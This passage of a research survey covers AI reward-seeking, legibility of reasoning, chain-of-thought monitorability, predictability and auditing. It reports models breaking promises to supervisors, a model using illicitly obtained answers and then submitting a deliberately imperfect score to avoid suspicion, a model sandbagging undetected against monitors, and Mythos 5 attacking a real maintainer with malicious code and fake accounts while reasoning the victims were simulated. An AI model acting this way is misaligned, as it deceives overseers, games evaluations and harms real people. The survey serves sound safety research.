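They could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognize a test. Instead they trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The documents for one copy implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy implied the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

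grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader favors them) − (share when the grader favors loops).

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favor. Using two copies rules out simpler explanations, since a model that had only read that graders like comprehensions might write more of them because the documents had brought them to mind, or because it inferred that users like them too.

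Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little over the run, so the later versions had not become more responsive to authority in general.

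A test of honesty produced a larger effect. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | If graders reward finishing the task | If graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
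| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what graders rewarded, so the later version was acting against its developers' stated wishes in the column where it broke its promise 87% of the time. It had broken promises about as often before reading any documents. The documents therefore changed its behavior mainly by making it more honest when it believed that graders rewarded honesty.

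Tests on models with known tendencies support the measure. The researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time. When another group trained the same model to exploit flaws in its rewards, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

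This is stronger evidence of strategy than either 2024 study offers, because the only planned difference between the two copies was what they had read about each party's preferences. The test is still artificial, because the beliefs were false and the versions of o3 had not been through the safety training that a developer would normally add. No people judged the answers, so the test does not measure whether reward-seeking produces errors that people miss. Højmark and colleagues argue that it would produce such errors when the grader is flawed, since a model that seeks the grader's approval will aim for what looks correct.

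Newer models may also recognize that they are being tested. The researchers describe GPT-5.5 recognizing the conflict between grader and user as an evaluation and choosing the user's preferred style. In that case, a small gap would be weak evidence that a model does not seek reward.

Højmark and colleagues also cite an example of such reasoning outside this test. In Anthropic's account, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the right answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." This is a single case, but it bears directly on training for expectations because the model matched its result to what an observer would find believable. An expectation predictor would probably have scored that result higher than a perfect one.

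Not every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. One small replication cannot overturn the o3 result, and Olmo 3 may have had much less of this training. Still, the result suggests that reward-seeking depends on how developers train a model and for how long.

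### Why reward-seeking might spread

Two recent pieces of theory address when training would favor reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to compare such reasoning with habits that earn reward in only one kind of task. If developers divide a fixed amount of training equally among 100 kinds of task, a habit that works in only one receives a hundredth of the reinforcement, while working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all 100. If what a model learns in one task carries over to the others, the advantage of this general approach grows as training becomes more varied.

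In this simplified model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework. It breaks down the change in how common a trait is by the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can quantify arguments they could previously make only in words. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. Apollo Research's tests on several training methods and models are good support for using the framework to describe how traits spread, but they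 do not establish how much reward-seeking any particular commercial model will acquire.

When a model learns a shortcut, developers usually add training cases where the shortcut fails. This works against a program that passes only two easy tests, because the program fails harder ones. It may not work against a policy that has learned to anticipate its grader, because that policy will anticipate the harder tests too. If one expectation predictor scored every task, learning to model it would increase the policy's reward throughout training.

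## What legibility costs in accuracy

If people miss errors because they cannot follow an AI's work, developers can train the AI to produce work that is easier to follow. Robots that conform to people's expectations often take longer routes or make extra trips as a result. A language model trained to be easy to follow might give more wrong answers, because training that favors clear solutions can steer it away from correct ones that are hard to explain.

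Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, calls any extra cost of aligning an AI system an alignment tax. One kind is a performance tax, which is the drop in score on a task between an ordinary model and its aligned version. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax* when it comes from training a model to be checkable as well as correct.

Leike also suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to match an unaligned model's performance. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. Leike thinks that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch, but that using ten or a hundred times as much computing power could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research.

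### Training only for correct answers

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on grade-school math using a program that rewarded only correct final answers, to see what happens without any pressure for legibility. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply as the solutions ran into the length limit.

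The workers who had 45 seconds to judge each solution from the prover-verifier game also judged this model's solutions from before training and after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. They reliably told correct solutions from incorrect ones before training, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to spot mistakes. The time limit makes long solutions especially hard to judge, so the experiment does not show how well a reader with more time would have done.

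Kim and Lee put the accuracy of the more readable model from the prover-verifier game at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained on correctness alone. The loss in accuracy might look smaller when measured by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. The 60% model would reach 84% with two attempts per problem if the attempts failed independently and a checker always recognized a right answer. But real attempts tend to fail on the same problems, so matching 80% would probably take more than two.

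Someone who checks answers might still prefer the less accurate model. Suppose a user finds the 80% model's answers too hard to follow and accepts all 100 of them, but catches 30 of the 40 wrong answers from the more readable 60% model. The user is left with 80 right and 20 wrong answers from the first model, and 60 right and 10 wrong from the second. The 60% model is more useful if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

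The 20-point gap may also overstate how much accuracy is lost to legibility. Kirchner and colleagues note that their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text, which may have limited its accuracy. The prover also had to play the sneaky role, which they suspect contributed to the helpful prover's loss of accuracy at the end of each round. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when.

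### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve a problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn its working into a clear proof. In February 2026 Kim and Lee tried this with what they call a *decoupled* prover-verifier game:

1. **Train a solver.** The solver earns reward only for right final answers. The researchers then stop training it and collect 16 of its solutions to each problem.
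2. **Rewrite the solutions.** A second model, the *translator*, plays two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.
3. **Train a verifier.** A smaller model learns to tell rewritten solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.
4. **Train the translator.** It earns reward for convincing the verifier while keeping to its role.
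5. **Repeat.** As in the original game, both models start afresh in each round, and the verifier's training data grows.

The faithful role is awkward when the solver is wrong, because the translator then has to defend a wrong answer. In these cases, Kim and Lee subtract points for a rewrite that the verifier finds more convincing than average, but they subtract even more for a less convincing one, so the translator still has some incentive to make wrong answers look right.

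They prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' definition, theirs does not require the answers to be right, so a model that makes mistakes can count as checkable as long as the verifier rejects them.

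On 1,024 test problems, the models' accuracy was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

With the translator added, the system solved about one fewer problem out of 1,024. The design nearly guarantees such a small loss, because the prompt gives the translator the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. They report that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first.

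One of their examples shows why a shorter solution may not be easier to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The faithful translator's final version states the 42, calculates 126 for the second day, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Readers can easily do the missing addition here, but they might not be able to supply a missing step in a difficult proof.

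The 22.3% figure is also a weak estimate of how much the original game reduces accuracy. The prover in that game had to write its finished proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say could have been another main cause of the loss. The original game also ran for only four rounds, while the decoupled game ran for eight. Both games used small models. The experiment shows that a separate translator can preserve a solver's accuracy, but it doesn't show how much easier the translator makes the solver's answers to check.

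### What a rewritten proof leaves out

A translation counts as faithful in this game if it has the same final answer as the original, even if it does not describe how the solver reached that answer. Suppose a solver finds the answer to a math problem in a leaked answer key. The translator could still write a sound proof, and a reader who checked the proof would be right to trust the answer. But the reader would not learn about the answer key, so could not predict how the solver would do on a problem without one.

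For a math problem, the proof may be all that anyone needs, but a correct explanation of the result is less adequate for an AI agent that acts on its own. A translator could correctly explain why a coding assistant's finished program works and omit that the assistant deleted a backup while writing it. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility from explainability, which accounts for the model's reasoning. If developers used an expectation predictor to score only the translations, training would change how the work looked but not how the solver behaved.

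A translator avoids the loss of accuracy, but developers have to train a second model, which adds what Leike calls a development tax, and use more computing power to run it on every answer.

In return, the solver's own reasoning is under no pressure to look convincing. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training this reasoning to be legible could make a model more likely to hide its intent. With a separate translator, people could use the proof to check the answer and, if the original reasoning is readable, look there for signs of misconduct.

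### How readable recent models' reasoning is

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning leads to a well-rewarded answer, without directly supervising the text. Given the results of the correctness-only experiment, one might expect the text to become unreadable.

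Models' reasoning was still mostly legible in late 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a language model rate the reasoning of five models from 0 to 4 on *legibility*, whether a person could follow it, and *coverage*, whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. As a percentage of the maximum, legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. To check the rater, the researchers also had it score garbled versions of the reasoning, which received between 0% and 50% for legibility.

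These scores may be too high. The rater did not penalize length or wrong turns, either of which could keep a reader with 45 seconds from following a solution. The researchers also included only hard problems that the models had solved, so that confusion on failed problems would not lower the scores. But the workers in Kirchner and colleagues' study had the most trouble with problems that the model often got wrong.

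Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a more demanding test. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, cut them off at different points, and scored each model on how well its partial reasoning helped small language models finish the problems correctly. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39. Reasoning can be easy to read and still leave out what a weaker reader needs. Emmons and colleagues' rater had given GPT-OSS-120B 99.7% for legibility, but the model ranked 11th out of 12 on this test, despite being the most accurate at 81%.

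The missing steps seem to make errors harder to catch. A small model tried to identify the faulty reasoning on math problems that most of the models got wrong. Its score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of errors it caught with the share of its warnings that were right. It scored 0.47 on reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, 0.63 on reasoning from the smaller and less accurate GPT-OSS-20B, and 0.85 on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, helpful reasoning did not make errors easier to catch, probably because the small model did not know enough science to recognize a false statement.

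Accuracy and legibility did not always conflict. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for how much its reasoning helped the small models, while DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth for accuracy and third for helpfulness. A correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. The most helpful reasoning also tended to be long, at roughly 4,000 tokens or more for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. A person might find a shorter version easier to use, but the study had no human readers.

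Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is inevitable or arises because developers have not trained for legibility. The second explanation is plausible because they also found almost no link between the scores three existing reward models gave to correct reasoning and how much that reasoning helped a weaker model.

### Keeping reasoning readable

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a direct test of how one form of readability affects accuracy. Some models switch between languages while reasoning, which makes the text hard to follow. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without an extra reward for keeping to one language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, math scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. Reasoning in a single language can still be confusing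 in other ways.

Harder tasks can also make a model stop reasoning in the user's language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model of the same size in eight languages. When the questions were in Bengali, its reasoning was 97.9% consistent with that language on easy tasks but 1.6% consistent on tasks of medium difficulty. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had no comparable drop in any of the eight languages. A developer who tested the DeepSeek model only on easy questions would have missed the drop.

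Imposing readability after training seems to reduce accuracy more. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models did not reliably follow instructions to reason in a particular language. A prompting trick that forced them to use that language often made their answers less accurate. Models may reason less well in languages they have seen less of, in which case developers would have to improve those skills during training.

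How much accuracy a model loses when developers prevent unreadable reasoning also depends on why that reasoning appears. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." A comment on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* argues that this was not an efficient private language, since repeating a word would serve no purpose in one. The model's style may have drifted because nothing in its training kept it close to human writing. If so, a mild reward for ordinary prose should reduce accuracy only slightly. The loss would be larger if the strange wording helps the model reach its answers. Developers could test this by rewording the reasoning and checking whether the model still solves the problem.

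Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had little causal effect on the answers to math questions. Making those steps more readable should barely reduce accuracy, but reading them would also reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

### Readable reasoning that reveals less

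A different concern with the newest models is that their reasoning may leave things out even when people can read it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

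*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the leading developers publish about monitoring their models' reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but described the model's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation." Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report readability separately from *faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. They suggest several tests because the text can be unfaithful in different ways. For example, if changing the reasoning does not change the answer, the model may have reached that answer another way.

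Rewarding readable reasoning would therefore not be enough to make a model's behavior predictable. Developers could reward the model for revealing more, but to do that they would need to know what it had left out. Penalizing suspicious content could make matters worse because, as Davies and Bearman note, it can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behavior.

Legibility could also reduce performance more as models come to depend less on written reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. Experimental models can already do some reasoning in internal states that never become text. Developers who wanted all of a model's reasoning in writing would have to give up whatever speed or ability it gained by working without text. The small loss of accuracy in the *DeepSeek-R1* test does not include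 that loss, because both versions of the model reasoned in words.

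## Whether predictability holds on cases nobody checked

Readable reasoning helps people check the task at hand, but anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI also needs to know what it will do on tasks nobody has checked. Training gives direct evidence only that the policy matched a learned predictor's estimates on the training tasks. The policy might not match the predictor's estimates on new tasks, or it might match them but still behave in ways real people don't expect.

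### Predicting a model from its explanations

One way to measure predictability is to give someone a model's explanations and ask them to predict its behavior on new inputs. The more the explanations help, the higher the model's *simulatability*. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb." This rule would be bad because the model would refuse to discuss bomb disposal but might explain how to make a poison. If the statement were accurate, though, an auditor would know exactly when the model would refuse.

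How good an explanation sounds does not determine whether it passes this test. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a persuasive explanation may misdescribe how a model decides and lead people to trust the model where it fails.

Early simulatability studies used people as the predictors, which made them expensive and hard to expand. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers then replaced the people with language models, called *simulators*. A simulator can make far more predictions for the same money. But like an expectation predictor, it stands in for a human observer, and people may not be able to predict what it predicts correctly.

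### Training explanations and behavior to agree

Pres and colleagues' method, Self-CTRL, rewards a language model when its description of its own behavior agrees with what it does. Their clearest evidence that this extends to new cases is a test with imaginary coins. They taught a small model to imitate 100 biased coins by writing strings of heads and tails. The model also learned to state the probability of heads for half of the coins. For the other half, it could produce realistic flips but not describe them accurately.

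The researchers then used 40 of those coins to reward the model for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips, and tested it on the ten left out. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than giving the average for every coin. On the ten new coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of all 90 other coins scored 0.62, so the self-training worked about as well as training on true probabilities.

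Refusals are harder to test because a rule in ordinary language has no exact meaning. Pres and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 400 requests that a reasonable AI might either accept or refuse. Gemini then predicted what the trained model would do, both with and without seeing the model's stated rule. The researchers scored the rule's usefulness as

gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without rule) / (1 − accuracy without rule).

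A gain of 1 means that the rule removed every error, and a negative gain means that it made the predictions worse. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Version of the model | Accuracy without rule | Gain from rule | Implied accuracy with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0% | −0.09 | 71% |
| Explanations trained to fit behavior | 73.2% | 0.81 | 95% |
| Behavior trained to fit explanations | 78.5% | −0.29 | 72% |

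Training the behavior made the model somewhat easier to predict, but Gemini's predictions were more accurate without using the model's rules. Pres and colleagues think this happened because the rules were vague. A model following a vague rule drifts toward generally cautious, well-mannered behavior, which Gemini already predicted without the rules. The model's refusal rate on harmless everyday requests also rose from 1% to 10%.

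The increase from 73.0% to 78.5% is small for a test of 400 requests. If the two sets of predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so chance could explain the increase. A comparison model trained on a judge's opinion of its answers, without any stated rules, improved more clearly, to 81.5%. An AI can therefore become more predictable by behaving more conventionally, even if its explanations are no better.

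Pres and colleagues also suggest that the behavior-trained model may have followed its rules on training prompts but not on new ones. The scores used in training would not necessarily reveal this, because they came from a jury consisting of the same language model under eight different instructions. Those scores rose even on held-out requests, including two whole categories missing from the training data. But when Gemini wrote requests that the model's rules told it to refuse, the behavior-trained model refused only 62% of them, so satisfying the jury did not guarantee that the model would do what a different judge expected.

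Training the explanations worked much better for prediction but did little to improve the behavior. In one example, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritize. The original model wrote the policy although its rule seemed to forbid it. After explanation training, the model still wrote the policy, but this was now consistent with its rule, which had narrowed to cover only unrelated harms such as hacking credit card systems.

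The researchers did not test inputs designed to make the explanations fail. They expect the method to miss rare behaviors because it rewards explanations only for fitting behavior that occurs during training. When they applied it to Qwen3-8B, which seldom refused anything, the explanations improved little. A vague rule about refusals fitted the model's behavior as well as a precise one, so training did not favor the precise one.

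### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Gemini's 73% accuracy before seeing any rule illustrates the general problem that automated simulators can predict a model well without using its explanations. In September 2026 Poché and colleagues examined this problem in tests where a language model acts as the simulator and predicts the output of a simpler text classifier, such as one that reads a short biography and names the person's profession. The simulator sees some of the classifier's past decisions, with or without explanations, and predicts its decisions on new biographies.

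The classifier had gotten half of the test cases right and half wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true profession would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, a simulator scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the list of possible answers. Even if it matched every correct decision, it must also have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, apparently because it tended to make the same errors itself.

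Explanations improved these scores only slightly. In one comparison, two methods were used to describe what the classifier associated with dentists. One produced words such as "teeth" and "dentistry," while the other produced "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence that someone was not a dentist. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either description. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, instead of just to do the task, generally lowered its scores.

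Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators relied mainly on their own knowledge of the task. The explanations still led to statistically significant improvements in some comparisons, and the improvements were largest on a dataset with easily confused categories, such as anger and annoyance. One of the four simulators, Llama-3.1-8B, did not benefit in the same way as the others.

An earlier study tried to force simulators to use explanations by replacing the professions with labels such as "Class_0." Poché and colleagues showed that this was flawed too by testing an "explanation" that only linked Class_0 with "surgeon." It beat every real explanation method, even though it gave the meaning of the label and no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a baseline in future tests and using more cases where the model being explained makes mistakes.

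Unlike the raw accuracy figures, the gain that Pres and colleagues report subtracts what Gemini could predict without the rule, so it avoids the simplest version of this problem. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so one may anticipate another's mistakes better than a person can. A policy trained to suit an automated predictor could then look more predictable than its users would find it. Kirchner and colleagues did find that their helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge, but they tested people on the same kind of math problem used in training.

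### Forecasting the worst failures

Average accuracy is a poor measure of rare failures, which may be the ones that matter most. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot do something harmful, an evaluation with a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred.

Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating such risks from near misses. Their method gives each evaluation prompt a *risk score* for how close the model came to failing, such as the probability of a harmful reply on a suitable scale. If *S*(τ) is the share of prompts that score above τ, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line,

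log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b,

which researchers can extend to rarer prompts.

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, one in ten scores above 2, one in a hundred scores above 4, and the highest score is about 6. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2 points, so extending this trend gives a highest score of about 12 among a million prompts. If the model fails only at scores of 15 or more, it seems safe.

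Now suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that scores 20. The evaluation has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the forecast is still 12. But a million user prompts will contain about 100 that use the trick, and the model will fail on every one.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, analyzes when these forecasts go wrong. They are usually too high, which is safer than being too low. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-a-thousand event, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line tends to rise too fast. A missed kind of failure can instead make the forecast far too low.

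In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found this second error in practice. They tested 11 language models on real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11.

They solve this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They leave the forecasting method unchanged because, if a model's behavior on common prompts carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common prompts can do well. At each training step, they randomly split a large collection of prompts into a small evaluation set and a much larger set that represents use after release. They use the smaller set to forecast the highest scores in the larger one, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error, which they call the *forecastability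 loss*.

A model can reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their method on a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. When they trained the model without safeguards and with a fixed division of prompts, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by blocking any part of the update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

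With this safeguard, the method reduced the squared error on passwords left out of training by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which only tried to lower the risk, reduced it by less than a factor of 6. Both made leaks far less likely. In a second test, where an agent crossed a grid containing occasional traps, the new method improved the forecast 14-fold and ordinary training 15-fold, so training for predictability did not always have an advantage. After a simple statistical correction to the forecasts, the improvement was 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

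The researchers also tried a gentler version, which changed the model very little, on the real toxic prompts. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. This improvement is smaller, but it may be a better guide to ordinary use because the researchers did not design the failures themselves.

A model might also lower its risk score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from one of the larger models. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterward. Ordinary safety training also eliminated the leaks.

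These results show that predictability can extend to new inputs, including those that cause rare and severe failures, but only under restrictive conditions. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the new tests contained the same kinds of input as the training data. Developers also needed risk scores for a large collection of inputs that included the rare kinds, so the method has no training data if nobody can score the unchecked tasks.

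Schwarzer and Niekum cite a related method that comes closer to training against an expectation predictor. It rewards a policy for performing well and for making a learned predictor accurate at estimating that performance from a few short test runs. The policy can raise the predictor's accuracy by revealing more in those tests or by acting more predictably afterward. But the predictor learns from actual results, so it does not learn people's mistaken beliefs.

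### Auditing thirty random tasks

For common failures, a simple audit may be enough. Suppose an auditor suspects that an AI is system B from the earlier example, which is right on 99% of the 800 tasks that observers check and 40% of the 200 that they don't. Thirty tasks drawn at random from all 1,000 will include about six that normally go unchecked. If the auditor can work out the right answers, the chance that B gets all six right is

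0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

System A, which is right on 90% of both kinds of task, has a 53% chance of getting all six right, so that result is about 130 times more likely from A than from B. The number of unchecked tasks varies between samples. Allowing for this raises B's chance of getting them all right to about 2%, but the audit would still usually expose B.

The auditor has to look at the unchecked tasks separately. Across all 30 tasks, A would make three mistakes on average and B just under four, a difference too small to tell them apart. If the auditor knows which tasks normally go unchecked, drawing six from that group gives the same information with 24 fewer checks.

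Detecting rare failures requires much larger samples. If an AI fails on 1% of tasks, a random sample of 30 tasks will include no failures about 74% of the time. The auditor needs about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For example, in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had AI agents attempt the same hacking challenge 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in ten of these runs.

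Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs involved its own model Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times. Other models had one such run in 79 attempts. At that rate, a test with 30 runs would include no such run about two-thirds of the time.

### Biased samples and invisible errors

The audit works only if every task has the same chance of selection. Auditors may prefer tasks with known answers, avoid private conversations or reuse last year's test questions. Suppose tasks that normally go unchecked make up 2% of the auditor's collection instead of 20%. A sample of thirty tasks then has a 55% chance of including none of them, in which case B's record will look excellent.

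Schwarzer and Niekum tested a biased sample in the password game by forecasting the worst failures from only the mildest kind of prompt. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch corrected the error almost as well as training without one, but it required samples of the harsher prompts, so an auditor who doesn't know what a sample is missing cannot make the same correction.

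A random sample is also useless if the auditor cannot recognize the errors in it. People accepted about 65% of the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues' reading model gave after training. If an auditor accepted B's wrong answers at that rate, each unchecked task would appear correct 79% of the time, and the chance that all six appeared correct would rise from 0.4% to 24%. If the auditor missed every error, B would pass an audit of any size.

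This problem is likely to be common, since many tasks go unchecked because they are hard to check. Auditors can check a few of these tasks by spending more time on each than ordinary users could, bringing in experts or waiting for results. A bug that nobody can see in a program at first may become obvious after a month of use. But some errors may never become obvious, such as those in a subtly misleading summary of a long document.

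### Models that recognize tests

The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way during an audit as it does the rest of the time. Suppose B recognized 90% of audit tasks and got 99% of those right. Its accuracy on the normally unchecked tasks would appear to be 93%, and it would get all six audited tasks right 65% of the time. A larger audit would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 93%.

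The UK AISI incident shows how a model's beliefs about testing can affect its behavior. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as "personas." AISI says no real-world harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, October 2026) examines why the model acted this way.

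In the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

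After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers stated that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it still attacked in every run observed, even with all 16 additions, so predictions based on its answers would have been badly wrong. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

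Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favored a simulation, the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning." It could also mislead anyone monitoring the model's written reasoning, because the model describes the attack there as a harmless part of a test.

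Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, was the exception among the seven, but its good behavior is hard to interpret. Its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that noticed this generally did not attack. The researchers think this may explain part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulations too often for them to trust the results.

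A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore distort an evaluation in either direction. The model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its alignment, or worse if it thinks its victims are simulated. Evaluators might dismiss the worse behavior because the model believed that nobody could be hurt, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise against this. Mythos 5 also assumed that real people were simulated, and some models express the belief that they are in a simulation even in ordinary use.

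### When deception undermines the evidence

None of this shows that Mythos 5 behaved well in some tests in order to mislead anyone. Deliberate deception would be a harder problem, and Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that developers have to rule it out before they can learn much about how an AI will behave in new situations. The essay proposes four steps:

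1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions in situations where it could not successfully turn against people.
2. Make sure that it is not faking this good behavior.
3. Study how its behavior carries over from one kind of safe situation to another, until developers can justifiably predict what it will do in dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that forbid harmful behavior in those dangerous situations.

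The order of the second and third steps matters because a deceptive AI would be "adversarially messing with your evidence about how it will generalize." Developers might test it on a hundred new kinds of task and find a consistent pattern only because the AI behaved that way to deceive them.

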